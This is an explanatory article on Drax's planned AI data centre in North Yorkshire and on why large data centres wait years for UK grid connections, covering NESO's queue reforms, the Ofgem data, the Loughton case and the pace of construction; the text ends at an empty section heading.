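# The Drax data centre and the UK grid queue: using a power station's existing connection

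## What was announced at Drax in November 2026

On 3 November 2026 the energy company Drax announced plans for an AI data centre on the estate of its power station near Selby, in North Yorkshire. The first phase, which Drax aims to start in the first quarter of 2028, would draw up to 100 megawatts (MW) from the public grid through a connection the power station already has. A data centre is a building or group of buildings full of computer servers. One built for AI holds mostly specialised chips that train and run AI models and use a great deal of electricity.

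A grid connection is the physical link between a site and the electricity network, together with the contract that sets how much power may flow through it. In Britain, a developer seeking a new connection for a load of this size joins a queue and may wait years. The power station has had its connection for half a century, although its builders meant it for sending power out. If a data centre can take power in through the same link, other old power stations might offer a similar short cut. That is not yet certain, because Drax lists network approvals among the conditions for the first phase, along with planning permission, a tenant and a decision by each partner to commit the money.

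### The partners and the money

Drax signed the agreement with Brookfield, a Canadian investment manager, and Radiant, Brookfield's UK-headquartered AI infrastructure business. In its statement to the stock exchange, Drax called it an agreement "to develop a strategic partnership", which is not a contract to build anything.

Under the statement, Drax leads the first phase's work on land, planning and what it calls power integration, which includes managing electricity imports from the grid. Radiant leads on design and on finding customers. Before construction begins, Radiant wants commitments from an anchor tenant (the main customer, whose promise to rent the computing capacity makes the project financeable). A joint venture that Brookfield formed in 2025 with Qai, a Qatari AI company, is to provide the capital. Qai is a subsidiary of the Qatar Investment Authority, the country's sovereign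 wealth fund, according to *Drax plans a £20B AI data centre at Britain’s largest power station* (Stan, 2026).

Brookfield estimates that investment in the whole development could exceed £20 billion, with an initial £2.5 billion in the first phase. Both estimates include the chips, usually the most expensive part of an AI data centre, so they are a poor guide to the cost of the buildings or the electrical work. Spread over 100 MW, the initial £2.5 billion is £25 million per megawatt.

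The full project's £20 billion cost is about $26.8 billion at the exchange rate that Stan uses, which is more than the $20 billion joint venture that Brookfield and Qai announced. Even if the partners spent all of the joint venture's money in Yorkshire, finishing the site would take other funding, perhaps from lenders or from tenants who buy their own chips. The joint venture is large enough to cover the first phase, at roughly $3.4 billion.

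### Three phases

Drax and its partners describe a development in three steps, and the source of the electricity changes after the first.

| Phase | Period | Capacity | Where the power comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From the first quarter of 2028 | Up to 100 MW | The public grid, through the station's existing connection |
| 2 | 2028 to 2031 | 500 MW, as an addition or as a total | Drax's own generators |
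| 3 | After 2031 | No figure given, but enough to take the site past 1,000 MW | Drax's own generators |

In the second and third phases, the data centre would sit behind the meter, meaning a generator on the same site would supply it without using the public grid. Only the first phase has a target opening date. Drax describes its plans for the other two as an "ambition to develop options", and the second also depends on government consent under the station's subsidy contract. Most of the £20 billion headline figure is for these later, less certain phases.

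The company's documents give different sizes for phase 2. The highlights of the stock exchange statement give "an additional 500MW" between 2028 and 2031, which would bring the site to 600 MW. The joint press release and Drax's project page, *Enabling the UK's digital future*, instead describe an ambition to ramp up to 500 MW. That wording implies a total of 500 MW, with phase 2 adding only 400 MW. Further down, the stock exchange statement refers to "options for 500MW of data centre capacity", which could mean either 500 MW in total or an additional 500 MW.

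The larger total, 600 MW, is more likely. Under the subsidy contract, Drax may ask to use up to 500 MW of its generating capacity for a data centre. Phase 1 would use none of that allowance because its 100 MW would come from the grid, so the full 500 MW would remain for the second phase. Stan also reads the second phase as "another 500MW".

Drax's idea for a data centre was nearly a year old when the announcement came. Data Centre Review's *Drax outlines 100MW data centre plan at Selby power station* (2025) reported in December 2025 that a 100 MW facility could be running by 2027, and that Drax had not yet applied for planning permission. Place Yorkshire's *Drax unveils data centre ambitions*, from the same period, mentions growth to more than 1 gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) from 2031. Bioenergy Insight's later *Drax posts record renewable generation* put the full site at 1.2 GW, with the first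 100 MW still due from 2027.

In a trading update to investors in September 2026, Drax (2026) described the first phase as about 100 MW in front of the meter, meaning it would be supplied from the public grid. The November announcement added the partners and the source of capital. By then the opening had slipped from 2027 to early 2028, and the planning application was still in preparation.

### The site and its missing coal units

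The estate covers more than 1,000 acres beside one of the country's largest substations, where power lines meet and transformers change the voltage. Drax says the site has about 4 GW of grid access and 2.6 GW of working generation. It also cites the station's cooling systems, which are useful to a data centre because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and nearby fibre-optic lines, which can give customers the fast link they need to their machines.

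The difference between 4 GW and 2.6 GW comes from two coal units that have since closed. Britain's state-owned generating board built the station in two halves, the first in the 1970s and the second in the 1980s. Each half had three generating units of about 660 MW, so the six together could produce nearly 4 GW. According to Place Yorkshire, it was once the largest coal-fired power station in Western Europe. Between 2013 and 2018 Drax converted four of the units to burn biomass (compressed wood pellets), and those four account for the 2.6 GW. Drax stopped selling coal power commercially from the other two in 2021 and closed them for good in 2023.

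Their closure removed about 1.3 GW of generation but left the lines and the substation in place. The new plan would reuse some of this equipment. Majid reports in *Drax to open first data centre and scale back pellet production* that the data centre would import its power through infrastructure that originally supported coal generation.

The phrase "grid access" can refer to export or import capacity. A power station holds export capacity, a contracted right to send power into the grid, but a data centre needs import capacity, a contracted right to draw power from it. For a large generator, export capacity is called transmission entry capacity. The 4 GW figure matches what the six old units could send out, and Drax does not say how much of it, if any, is a right to import.

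The station is the UK's largest single source of renewable electricity by output. Its generation is dispatchable, meaning operators can turn it up or down to match demand, unlike wind or solar power. British rules count its wood pellets as renewable fuel, but burning them releases carbon dioxide, and Stan reports that analysts call the plant Britain's biggest emitter of the gas.

### What 100 megawatts means

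A megawatt is a million watts. It measures power, the rate at which a machine uses or produces electricity. A megawatt-hour (MWh) measures energy, the amount that has flowed over time. A machine that draws one megawatt for one hour uses one megawatt-hour. Connection contracts are written in megawatts because lines and transformers have to withstand the highest flow a site may ever demand. Electricity bills depend largely on megawatt-hours.

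A data centre drawing 100 MW continuously would use 876,000 MWh a year. A typical British home uses somewhat under 3 MWh a year, so this is roughly the consumption of 300,000 homes. The real figure would be lower, because 100 MW is a maximum and no data centre runs at full power all the time. AI computing is still a much steadier load than a town, where demand falls every night.

A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, a generation that went on sale in 2024 and 2025, draws around 125 kilowatts. A hundred megawatts would run about 800 such racks, or some 58,000 chips. A data centre that opens in 2028 would presumably use newer chips that draw more power, and so hold fewer of them.

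The 100 MW figure for phase 1 is also ambiguous. The detailed part of Drax's statement describes it as up to 100 MW "of compute capacity". If that means the servers alone, the site would draw more than 100 MW from the grid, because cooling and electrical losses add to the load. With a plausible overhead of 20 per cent, the connection would have to carry 120 MW.

Drax says the data centre would be among the largest now in the UK. Its capacity would be one-sixtieth of the 6 GW of data centres that the government aims to have by 2030, a target Drax cites on its project page. One of the power station's four biomass units can produce more than six times as much power as the data centre's capacity.

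### Who runs the grid

Britain's electricity travels over two kinds of network. The transmission network uses high-voltage lines and substations to carry bulk power across the country, at 275,000 or 400,000 volts in England and Wales. Local distribution networks take power from it, lower the voltage in stages and deliver the power to homes and most businesses.

Raising the voltage moves the same power with less current, which reduces the energy lost as heat because that loss is proportional to the square of the current. Sending 100 MW at 400,000 volts takes about 144 amperes in each of a circuit's three wires. At 33,000 volts, a common level on local networks, it takes about 1,750 amperes, and the same wires would lose nearly 150 times as much energy. Local networks also seldom have 100 MW to spare at any one point. Large power stations and some of the largest consumers therefore connect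 directly to the transmission network, as Drax does.

Three bodies matter most for a connection at that level. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) is the public body that runs Britain's electricity system, though it owns no power lines. Its control room balances supply and demand second by second. NESO also signs the contracts that let users connect to the transmission network and manages the queue of projects waiting to connect. The consumers' part of this queue is called the demand queue, and it consists of projects that hold or seek a contract to draw power but have not yet connected.

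National Grid Electricity Transmission, a private company, owns the transmission lines in England and Wales and the high-voltage substation beside the power station. It works out what equipment a new or altered connection needs, then builds and maintains it. The company is sometimes confused with NESO because their names are similar and NESO was part of the same corporate group until the government bought it in 2024. Since then, National Grid Electricity Transmission has had no say in running the control room.

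Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, licenses both, approves the rules for connections and network charges, and limits how much National Grid Electricity Transmission may earn from its customers. It does not normally decide on individual connections. NESO is responsible for the contract to import power for the first 100 MW at Drax, and National Grid Electricity Transmission is responsible for any change to the substation.

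## How a large site gets a new grid connection, and why it takes years

Suppose a developer wants to build a 100 MW data centre, the size of Drax's first phase, on a site with no link to the transmission network. The developer first has to win a contract for import capacity, which should take no more than about a year and a half under the current rules. National Grid Electricity Transmission then has to build the equipment listed in the contract, which can take a decade or longer.

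### Getting a contract

NESO takes applications only during set windows. There will probably be two a year, according to the UK Government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026), a consultation on the connection rules. The developer has to pay a fee and show that the project is ready, with evidence about land and planning. Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a consultation on data centre connections, calls the cost of joining the queue "very low" and says it has traditionally reflected the cost of studies and administration.

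A developer seeking a new connection in late 2026 may have to wait even to apply. NESO closed the transmission queue to new projects at the end of June 2025. It was still closed in March 2026, while NESO and the network companies revised the offers for projects already in the queue. The last of those offers are not due until 2027.

After a window closes, engineers at National Grid Electricity Transmission study how the new load would affect the network. They add the data centre's 100 MW to a computer model and check that every line and transformer would stay within its limits when demand is high. This must hold even with a circuit out of action, because otherwise a single fault could black out a whole area. NESO sets the planning assumptions for the study, as National Grid (2026) explained in a customer webinar. If the engineers find an overload, they design reinforcement, meaning the new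 or upgraded lines, transformers and substations the network needs before it can serve more load.

NESO should make its offer within seven and a half months of the window closing. The offer contains a connection date, a list of works and their cost, according to *Connections Reform/What Next* (2025), a NESO handbook for customers. The developer pays for works that serve the data centre alone, such as the cable to the site and the switchgear at the substation end. Other works reinforce the wider network and serve many users, and electricity customers in general pay for most of these through network charges.

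The developer has 90 days to sign. A project on a local distribution network gets only 30, according to National Grid's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). If the network company has begun spending on the works, the developer then has another 30 days to post security, a deposit or bond that covers the company's costs if the project falls through. NESO says the first payment can range from zero to several million pounds, and it revises the requirement every six months.

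A developer waits up to six months for a window and seven and a half for the offer, then has three months to sign and one to post security, which comes to about 17 months. Most of a ten-year wait for a connection is therefore due to what has to happen after the developer signs.

The security rules also help explain why developers apply for connections they may never use. Ofgem says that consumers of electricity face higher upfront securities than generators do, but also that holding a place in the queue is cheap. Both can be true because the security is tied to spending on the connection work. If National Grid Electricity Transmission has no reason to start that work for several years, the developer may have nothing to guarantee until then. At Ofgem's average of £9.5 million per megawatt, a 100 MW data centre costs £950 million to build. The connection contract lets the developer make that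 investment but doesn't oblige it to, and land with a connection and planning permission sells for much more than land without them.

### Building the connection

The data centre needs planning permission, and the electrical works may need separate consent. In England, a new overhead line at transmission voltage that runs for more than two kilometres generally needs development consent from a government minister. Examination and decision take about a year and a half after the network company applies, and the surveys and public consultation beforehand can take longer. An underground cable to a nearby substation needs far less approval, so a site like Drax, right beside a large substation, has an advantage whether or not it can reuse a connection contract.

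The network company then needs equipment and specialist crews, and both are scarce. In 2025 the wait for a large power transformer could reach four years, because few factories can build them and utilities in many countries were ordering at once. Once the equipment is on site, crews often have to switch off existing circuits before they can safely connect new ones. NESO can allow only so many of these outages, which the industry calls system access, without putting supplies at risk.

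Much of the present grid dates from the 1950s to the 1970s. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found in September 2026 that planning, supply chains and system access all remained significant risks to the upgrades the government wants by 2030. The audit office counted 50 of 56 upgrades on course to finish after the date it calls optimal, according to *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026), a newsletter for the construction industry.

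Funding can also add years. Eastern Green Link 1 is an undersea cable from Torness in Scotland to Hawthorn Pit in the north-east of England. According to the same newsletter's *Grid lock* (2026), planners first proposed the cable in 2009, and it received full construction funding in 2024. The system operator said the grid needed it by 2027, but in December 2023 its owners had already asked Ofgem to excuse 480 days of delay. A cable of that size is an extreme case, and few data centres would depend on it directly. But if a customer's contract depends on a reinforcement, the network company cannot fully connect that customer until the reinforcement is complete.

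The last step is energisation, when engineers test the equipment that isolates faults, check that the site meets the technical rules and switch on the supply. This step is short compared with the earlier ones. The data centre can then draw power up to its import capacity, though it may take a year or more to install enough chips to need all of that power.

No official average gives a good measure of how long the whole process usually takes. The audit office found that the government, Ofgem and NESO were not yet tracking whether connections were getting faster, and NESO's published results do not compare the dates it offers with the dates developers asked for. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, in its guide for data centre investors, *The Energy Nexus* (2026), mentions offers of connection dates in 2037 or later and waits of up to 15 years. These are the worst cases, and the firm sells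 advice on avoiding such delays. In *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament, Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026) say only that the process can take years.

### How an unbuilt project delays a ready one

Shortages of transformers and crews would slow construction even if every project in the queue were genuine. Speculative projects add to the delay by lengthening the list of things to build. Ofgem calls a project speculative if it has no credible customer, or if its developer does not seem willing and able to finish it.

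An imaginary substation has four transformers, each able to carry 300 MW. It has to keep working if one fails, so its safe limit is 900 MW. Existing customers draw 350 MW at the busiest time of year, which leaves 550 MW spare. The developer of a speculative project then signs a contract for 500 MW. The developer of a 100 MW data centre applies next, with land, planning permission and money already in place.

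| | With the 500 MW contract | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing peak demand | 350 MW | 350 MW |
| Speculative project | 500 MW | 0 MW |
| Ready data centre | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Total load to plan for | 950 MW | 450 MW |
| Safe limit | 900 MW | 900 MW |

With the speculative contract in the model, the substation is 50 MW short, so National Grid Electricity Transmission has to add a fifth transformer, which would raise the safe limit to 1,200 MW. If that takes five years and the data centre's own cable and switchgear take two, the ready project waits an extra three years because of a load that may never exist. Without that contract, the substation would be only half full after the data centre connected.

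It also matters when the speculative developer gives up. If it does so in the first year, the engineers can redo the study, cancel the transformer and bring the data centre's date forward. If it waits until the fourth year, the transformer is nearly finished, the data centre has already been through most of the delay, and customers pay for equipment that nobody needs yet. A developer has little reason to leave early if its contract costs little to keep.

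NESO can assume that some projects will drop out when it plans for a large region, because it can average across many projects. That doesn't work at a single substation, where a 500 MW project either goes ahead or doesn't. If planners allow for only 20 per cent of the contracted capacity and the project is built, the substation cannot safely supply it, even though the developer has a signed agreement. Ofgem therefore says that network companies have to plan for such projects and give them a place in the sequence of works.

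Delays also spread between projects that depend on the same network reinforcement. If the fifth transformer is also a condition of three other contracts, a late delivery pushes back all of their connection dates. If one project withdraws, the design may change, which can alter the cost and timing for the rest. Network planners also spend limited time studying projects that most planners do not expect to be built.

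### Tests of readiness and need

For many years NESO and its predecessor ran the queue first come, first served. This worked when there were few applications. Then the queue grew tenfold in five years, to more than 700 GW of generation and storage. NESO (2025) estimated that this was about four times what Britain would need in 2030. Wind farms and batteries that were ready to build waited behind others that had stalled.

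In April 2025 Ofgem approved a new system, known as TMO4+, under which NESO sorts projects through two gates. A project that passes Gate 2 gets a confirmed place and a connection date, while one that stays at Gate 1 keeps an agreement with only an indicative date and can apply again later. To pass Gate 2, a power station or battery normally has to be ready and has to be needed, which means fitting within the amount of each technology that the government's Clean Power 2030 plan sets for each part of the country. NESO applied these tests to projects already in the queue as well as to future ones.

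On 8 December 2025, NESO announced the resulting pipeline of 283 GW of generation and storage, with 132 GW for 2030 and 151 GW for 2035. Another 99 GW of demand connections to the transmission network was never part of the original total of over 700 GW, so cutting that total to 283 GW did not remove any data centres from the demand queue.

The reform seems to have removed little demand from the queue. The government counted 96 GW of demand on the transmission network at the end of June 2025, slightly less than the 99 GW that NESO put in the new pipeline that December. The two counts may not cover exactly the same projects, but they are too close for the reform to have cut demand by much.

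Demand projects had to meet only the readiness test. Ofgem's *Demand Connections Reform* (2026) explains that the reform's designers did not restrict demand by need because the country wanted economic growth and electrification. Ofgem concedes that this "unintentionally led to what appears to be excessive growth". NESO also exempted demand when it paused new applications in January 2025 to prepare for the reform (NESO, 2025). Between November 2024 and June 2025 the total demand queue, including local networks, tripled from 41 to 125 GW.

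The breakdown of what lost its place on the generation side shows how much that exemption may have mattered. Anthony at GridteamAI took these figures from NESO's results data:

| Why the project has no fixed date | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chose Gate 1 | 205.7 GW | 37% |
| The developer never applied under the new rules | 127.3 GW | 23% |
| Ready, but over the limit for its technology | 217.3 GW | 39% |
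| Failed the readiness test | 4.5 GW | 1% |

The total, 554.8 GW, is larger than the headline fall in the queue, so the two figures evidently use different counts and the shares are a better guide. NESO formally rejected almost 50 times as much capacity for lack of need as for lack of readiness. The readiness test probably kept out more capacity than its 1 per cent share suggests, since some developers who stayed away must have known they would fail it, though NESO's results do not give their reasons. Still, if the same test had deterred many weak demand projects, the demand total should have fallen.

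Batteries made up 152.9 GW of the capacity that was ready but over the limit. Their developers have land and often a contract, which some have used for data centres instead. Ofgem found that at least 9 GW of the data centres in the transmission queue had switched from battery projects between May 2024 and August 2025. Several companies and industry groups told the regulator that more developers would have a financial reason to switch at the next window. The limit on batteries may therefore be adding data centres to the queue, which is part of the case for the tougher data centre rules Ofgem has proposed.

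The reform can still help some electricity users. Network companies have fewer power stations to plan for, so they can drop some reinforcement work and use the crews and equipment elsewhere. The government says the changes will avoid tens of billions of pounds of unnecessary work, but it accepts that the benefits depend heavily on location. Cancelling a line that would have carried wind power out of Scotland does little for a data centre waiting for a transformer near London. The reform also gave NESO no way to move an important demand project ahead of a less important one.

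The process has also run late. The window for existing projects closed on 26 August 2025, which made offers due by 10 April 2026, NESO told Ofgem when it asked for more time. Ofgem (2026) agreed to a new timetable in June. The law firm SHMA gives the revised deadlines as 30 September 2026 for the first phase of transmission offers and 31 January 2027 for the second. According to Anthony at GridteamAI, by the September deadline NESO had sent 91 per cent of its offers for 2030 projects and had reissued 51 per cent of the first offers it made to the most advanced projects.

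### What a promised date is worth

Advanced projects were promised that they could keep their existing connection date and connection point through the reform if they were due to connect by the end of 2026, or if they were due by the end of 2027 and had made significant progress. Across Britain, 340 projects qualified.

Ofgem's *Update on delays to connection dates for some TMO4+ Protected Projects* (February 2026) reported that 210 of the protected projects, or 62 per cent, would have their connection date or connection point changed. Only one of the 210 involves a new connection point, so nearly all of the changes are delays. Network problems caused around 135 of the changes, either alone or together with a delay by the developer. The developer alone caused the other 75.

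NESO (2025) and the three transmission companies had warned Ofgem about delays in a formal letter the previous October. They blamed problems such as planning consents and supply chains, and wrote that such delays were "not uncommon for projects in delivery". They read the promise to protect connection dates as meaning only that the reform itself would not move a date, and said it had never guaranteed that anyone could build the works in time. Some of the protected dates had already passed, and NESO argued that it would be in breach from the first day if it put them in a new contract.

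Ofgem accepted that an offer with an impossible date would help nobody, and told NESO to offer the earliest realistic date. But it refused to release NESO and the companies from their obligations, and began to investigate which delays they could have avoided.

The 62 per cent figure includes delays that would normally have emerged one by one, but appeared together because NESO had stopped updating many contracts in the usual way during the reform. The letter does not say how long the delays are, or how many of the projects are consumers rather than generators. For a developer who expects to do everything on time, the more useful number is the 135 projects with a network cause, which is 40 per cent of the 340. That is still a high rate for projects that were mostly within two years of connecting. A connection date in the 2030s is probably less reliable, because it depends on more works that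 nobody has started.

Under its current limits on transmission companies' earnings, Ofgem rewards the companies for meeting connection dates and penalises them for missing them. This encourages companies to build on time, but also to promise later dates. Ofgem has said that if companies routinely offer unreasonably late dates, it may audit all offers and change the targets.

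## How many data centres are waiting, and whether the queue is what holds them back

Ofgem's count of 7 December 2026 includes 373 data centre projects in Britain's demand queue. They hold or seek contracts for 75.8 GW, nearly 40 times the data centre capacity now running. Only 8.2 GW of that is due to connect by 2030, according to *Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds* (Campbell, 2026), an article for Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns against the power of large technology companies.

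Slow connections have delayed some of these projects. Many of the others have no customer and would probably fail even if the grid could supply them immediately. The size of the queue is therefore a poor guide to how much building the grid is holding back.

### How Ofgem counts the queue

The whole demand queue, which also includes factories, hydrogen plants and transport, grew from 41 to 125 GW between November 2024 and June 2025. Nearly all of that growth was on the transmission network, where Ofgem's count of contracted offers rose from 17 to 97 GW. The queue for local networks grew from 24 to 29 GW.

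In July 2026 Ofgem attributed about 73 GW of the queue to some 315 data centre projects, using NESO's surveys of developers, network companies' records and public company filings. Some of this evidence dates from spring 2026, so the 73 GW and 125 GW figures may refer to different dates.

| Size of data centre | Projects | Total capacity | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 MW | 11 | 76 MW | 0.1% |
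| 10 to 50 MW | 47 | 1,370 MW | 1.9% |
| 50 to 100 MW | 51 | 3,492 MW | 4.8% |
| 100 to 500 MW | 166 | 36,632 MW | 50.2% |
| 500 MW or more | 40 | 31,408 MW | 43.0% |

The average project asks for about 230 MW, more than twice the first phase at Drax. Britain has almost no sites of this size today. Alexander (2026), in *Inside the reality of Britain’s data centre boom*, found only one running data centre above 100 MW, a campus near Cardiff owned by the operator Vantage. Alexander compiled the data for Watershed Investigations, a journalism group, from trade directories, government data and company websites.

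The December count has 58 more projects than the July count but only about 2.8 GW more capacity, an average of less than 50 MW per extra project. With the transmission queue closed to new projects, the increase is unlikely to be a second surge. Better records of smaller sites could explain most of the increase, and some developers may have turned battery projects into data centres.

Two other totals often appear in the press. The lower, 50 GW, comes from a voluntary survey that NESO began in November 2025. Ofgem reported in February 2026 that the survey had identified about 140 data centres. The July count added 175 projects but only 23 GW, so the survey evidently included most of the largest sites and missed many smaller ones.

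The higher total, "at least 80 GW", comes from Ofgem's press release for its July consultation. The same release gives 73 GW further down and does not explain the difference. Total demand on the transmission network grew by 80 GW between November 2024 and June 2025, and somebody may have mistaken that growth for the data centres' share. Others repeated the larger number, for instance Bambridge (2026) in *UK energy regulator demands guarantees to stem ‘speculative’ data centers*. The consultation's 73 GW is the better figure for July because it comes with a breakdown that adds up.

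### The queue compared with what Britain uses

People usually compare the queue with peak demand, the most electricity the country uses at any one time. Ofgem puts the peak at 45 GW and Campbell puts it at 51.5 GW, so the queue is 1.7 or 1.5 times the peak.

Ofgem's figure covers Great Britain in the winter of 2025/26 and comes from NESO's data, while Campbell's is a government statistic for the whole United Kingdom. Northern Ireland's peak demand is less than 2 GW, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. The rest is probably due to what each figure includes. NESO's data measure demand on the transmission network, so they leave out the demand that small generators meet on local networks.

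Both comparisons exaggerate what the data centres would add, because a connection contract covers the most a site may draw. Data centres used 4.5 million MWh of grid electricity in 2024, according to official statistics cited in *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026). They therefore drew about 0.5 GW on average, while their capacity was around 2 GW. Clark and colleagues estimate that the sector uses 2.5 per cent of UK electricity, which would be closer to 0.9 GW. Even on this higher estimate, data centres use less than half their capacity on average.

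Sources agree much more closely on the 2 GW itself. NESO and the government both use it, and *Mapping the UK's data centres build out*, from the Centre for Inclusive Trade Policy (CITP), a university research centre, also arrives at 2.0 GW for the end of 2025. The number of buildings is less certain. CITP counts 348 live sites, the government more than 220 and Alexander 154. The difference hardly changes the total capacity, because small sites add so little. In Alexander's data, 93 of the 154 sites are below 10 MW and together account for only 324 MW.

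The government estimates that the country will need around 6 GW of data centre capacity by 2030, 4 GW more than it has now. Slightly under half of the 8.2 GW due by then would be enough. But the government has also described the 6 GW as capacity suitable for AI. Much of the existing 2 GW might not count, in which case up to three-quarters of the 8.2 GW would have to arrive on time. That would be difficult, given how many projects close to connection have recently had their dates moved.

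NESO expects far less data centre capacity to connect than is in the queue. Anthony at GridteamAI reports that NESO forecasts 8.7 GW of data centres connected in 2036. The increase of 6.7 GW over eleven years would be less than the capacity developers already have contracts to connect by 2030. NESO warned in its presentation that the pipeline "is likely to significantly overstate peak data centre demand".

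Building the 73 GW in the July count would cost £693 billion at Ofgem's average construction cost, or about 23 per cent of the UK's annual economic output. Ofgem compares this with the roughly $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together were expected to spend on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026. Developers would spread the British spending over many years, but would still need a large share of the world's investment in data centres.

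### Microsoft and the Loughton data centre

A planned data centre at Loughton in Essex is the clearest recent case of a project losing its customer while waiting for power. Nscale, a British company that builds AI data centres and rents out their computing capacity, announced the £2 billion scheme with Microsoft in September 2025. The site was to start with 50 MW of AI capacity and could grow to 90 MW. Nscale planned to install 23,040 Nvidia chips there in the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026).

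Nscale's data centre was due to get its electricity by the end of 2026. In July the news site The Next Web reported that Nscale could not get the power to switch it on, according to Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026). In October The Telegraph reported that the grid connection would not come until the 2030s. Microsoft confirmed on 19 October that it had pulled out of the deal, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026).

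Nscale blamed a "London-wide grid issue". The local network company, UK Power Networks, would not discuss the site but said that many data centres were waiting for work on the wider transmission network. The shortage of capacity at Loughton therefore seems to be on the transmission network, so the developer could not solve it by paying for its own cable.

It is less certain that the grid alone made Microsoft withdraw. Reuters identified no reason for the decision, and Nscale has had other difficulties, including a $1 billion loss in the first half of 2026 and a site in Norway that was six months late by October. But the two companies are still working together in Norway, Portugal and the United States, and Nscale has disclosed agreements with Microsoft worth $44 billion, according to *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026). The delay of at least three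 years at Loughton is a more likely explanation than a general loss of confidence in Nscale, which would have given Microsoft less reason to keep those projects.

Nscale says it remains committed to the site and is looking for other sources of power. But at least for this project, Britain has lost Microsoft, a customer that can go elsewhere. The chips Nscale had planned to install would be several years old by the 2030s, so Microsoft could not have waited and kept the same plan.

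### Pressure on west London

Data centre developers have long favoured west London because it has fibre-optic links and is close to business customers. In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned housebuilders in Ealing, Hillingdon and Hounslow that some large schemes might not get electricity until 2035, partly because data centres had taken up the spare capacity. Network companies later found ways to connect many of the smaller schemes sooner, but data centres have continued to apply for connections.

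Hounslow Council approved another data centre in August 2026, on a 12-acre site near Heathrow Airport. It needs a connection of 80 megavolt-amperes, or slightly less than 80 MW for a data centre. Ofgem responded that planning permission would not exempt a developer from its proposed queue rules. Koopman (2026), in *Ofgem warns on grid squeeze after Heathrow data centre approved*, adds that developers have requested about ten times as much capacity through the queue as London's existing data centres use. The figure comes from the Greater London Authority, which in November 2025 counted 99 sites in operation and 26 in planning.

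How long a London developer waits depends partly on its place in the queue, which better ordering can improve, and partly on how much the network can carry. Ofgem says the wider connection reforms have already brought forward 7.8 GW of projects by an average of six years, and New Energy World describes these as reforms to generation. But Electrical Review's *Ofgem targets speculative data centre projects holding grid capacity* points out that removing a failed project does not always free a usable connection for the next developer.

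### How much developers are building

On 29 October 2026, ten days after Microsoft confirmed its withdrawal, the research group Science Works published an analysis that cast doubt on whether the grid was the main obstacle. It found that only 13 per cent of Britain's planned data centre capacity was under construction, and that more than two-fifths had no announced tenant. Will Stone, a contributing author, said the report showed that "demand for UK compute might be low too".

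Koopman (2026), in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*, gives these results without the method, or the total of which the 13 per cent is a share. The total matters a great deal, because published counts of planned data centres differ by a factor of more than ten:

| What is counted | Capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Under construction at the end of 2025 | 0.87 GW | CITP |
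| Planned by companies that already run data centres | 5.3 GW | Alexander |
| Announced or permitted at the end of 2025 | 10.88 GW | CITP |
| All planned or announced projects, October 2026 | Nearly 20 GW | Alexander |
| Grid queue, December 2026 | 75.8 GW | Campbell |

In another count, the construction data firm Barbour ABI found 173 projects totalling more than 14 GW in September 2026, as reported in ServerNews' *173 проекта на 14 ГВт* (2026).

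Science Works cannot have used the grid queue as its total, since 13 per cent of 75.8 GW would be almost 10 GW under construction. CITP's figure is 0.87 GW, which would be 13 per cent of a total between 6 and 7 GW. Developers would have to add about that much to quadruple Britain's capacity by 2030, which Koopman's article describes as their plan. If Science Works did count only the projects planned for this decade, 13 per cent is a worse result than it would be for a list that ran into the 2040s.

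A low share of projects under construction does not show why the rest have not started building. Suppose every project spent six years getting land, permission and power, then two years being built. If new projects entered at a steady rate, only a quarter would be under construction at any time, even if none failed. If the number of projects had just tripled, the share would be much lower, because most would still be in their first years.

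The table shows that more than 55 GW of the capacity in the queue, nearly three-quarters of the total, does not appear in Alexander's list of planned and announced projects. Some developers keep quiet until they have bought the land, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Much of the missing capacity is probably for sites that nobody has yet seriously tried to build.

Developers, however, told NESO in the voluntary survey that 71 data centres, totalling about 20 GW, had reached a final investment decision, the point at which a company commits the money to build. Ofgem took this as evidence of "a significant volume of mature data centre projects". If Ofgem is right, the grid is holding back funded projects with ten times the capacity of Britain's present data centres.

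The claim is hard to reconcile with the other counts. Twenty gigawatts would cost about £190 billion at Ofgem's average and is more than 20 times what CITP found under construction. A company that has committed the money usually starts work soon afterwards unless it is waiting for power, as some of these developers may well be. But they also had a reason to appear advanced, because they were describing their own progress to the body that manages the queue while Ofgem was considering how to remove weak projects from it.

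### Planning permission and construction

Koopman reports that most proposed capacity is still in the planning pipeline. A long wait for the grid can keep a project there. In England, planning permission normally lapses if work does not begin within three years, so a developer with a connection date in the 2030s has little reason to seek it now. Councils could also be an obstacle, as local opposition to data centres has grown.

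Planning permission is also becoming easier to get. Councils in England now have to give substantial weight to the national need for data centres, and under a draft policy ministers would decide on projects above 100 MW, with a presumption in favour of approval. Even a contested application usually takes only a year or two. The trade body techUK's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* puts the wait for a grid connection at up to eight years. techUK represents companies that want faster connections, and its figure is a maximum, but the gap is wide enough that planning is probably the shorter delay for most large sites.

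Construction also causes delays. The property adviser Savills' *UK Data Centre Building Capacity* (2026) calls power the "primary gatekeeper of growth", but finds that rising costs, labour shortages and long waits for equipment are widening the gap between projects with planning permission and those in operation. Developers may also need rights over other people's land for cables and pipes.

The recent pace of building is far below what the government's estimate requires. Developers completed a record 231 MW in 2025, up from 191 MW in 2024, according to Savills figures in ITPro's *The UK is running on fumes* (2026). They added 48 MW in the first quarter of 2026 and expected to finish another 66 MW by the end of the year, bringing the 2026 total to about half that of 2025. At the record pace, adding 4 GW would take 17 years. The 100 MW at Drax would equal more than two-fifths of the capacity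 completed in 2025.

### Whether there are enough customers

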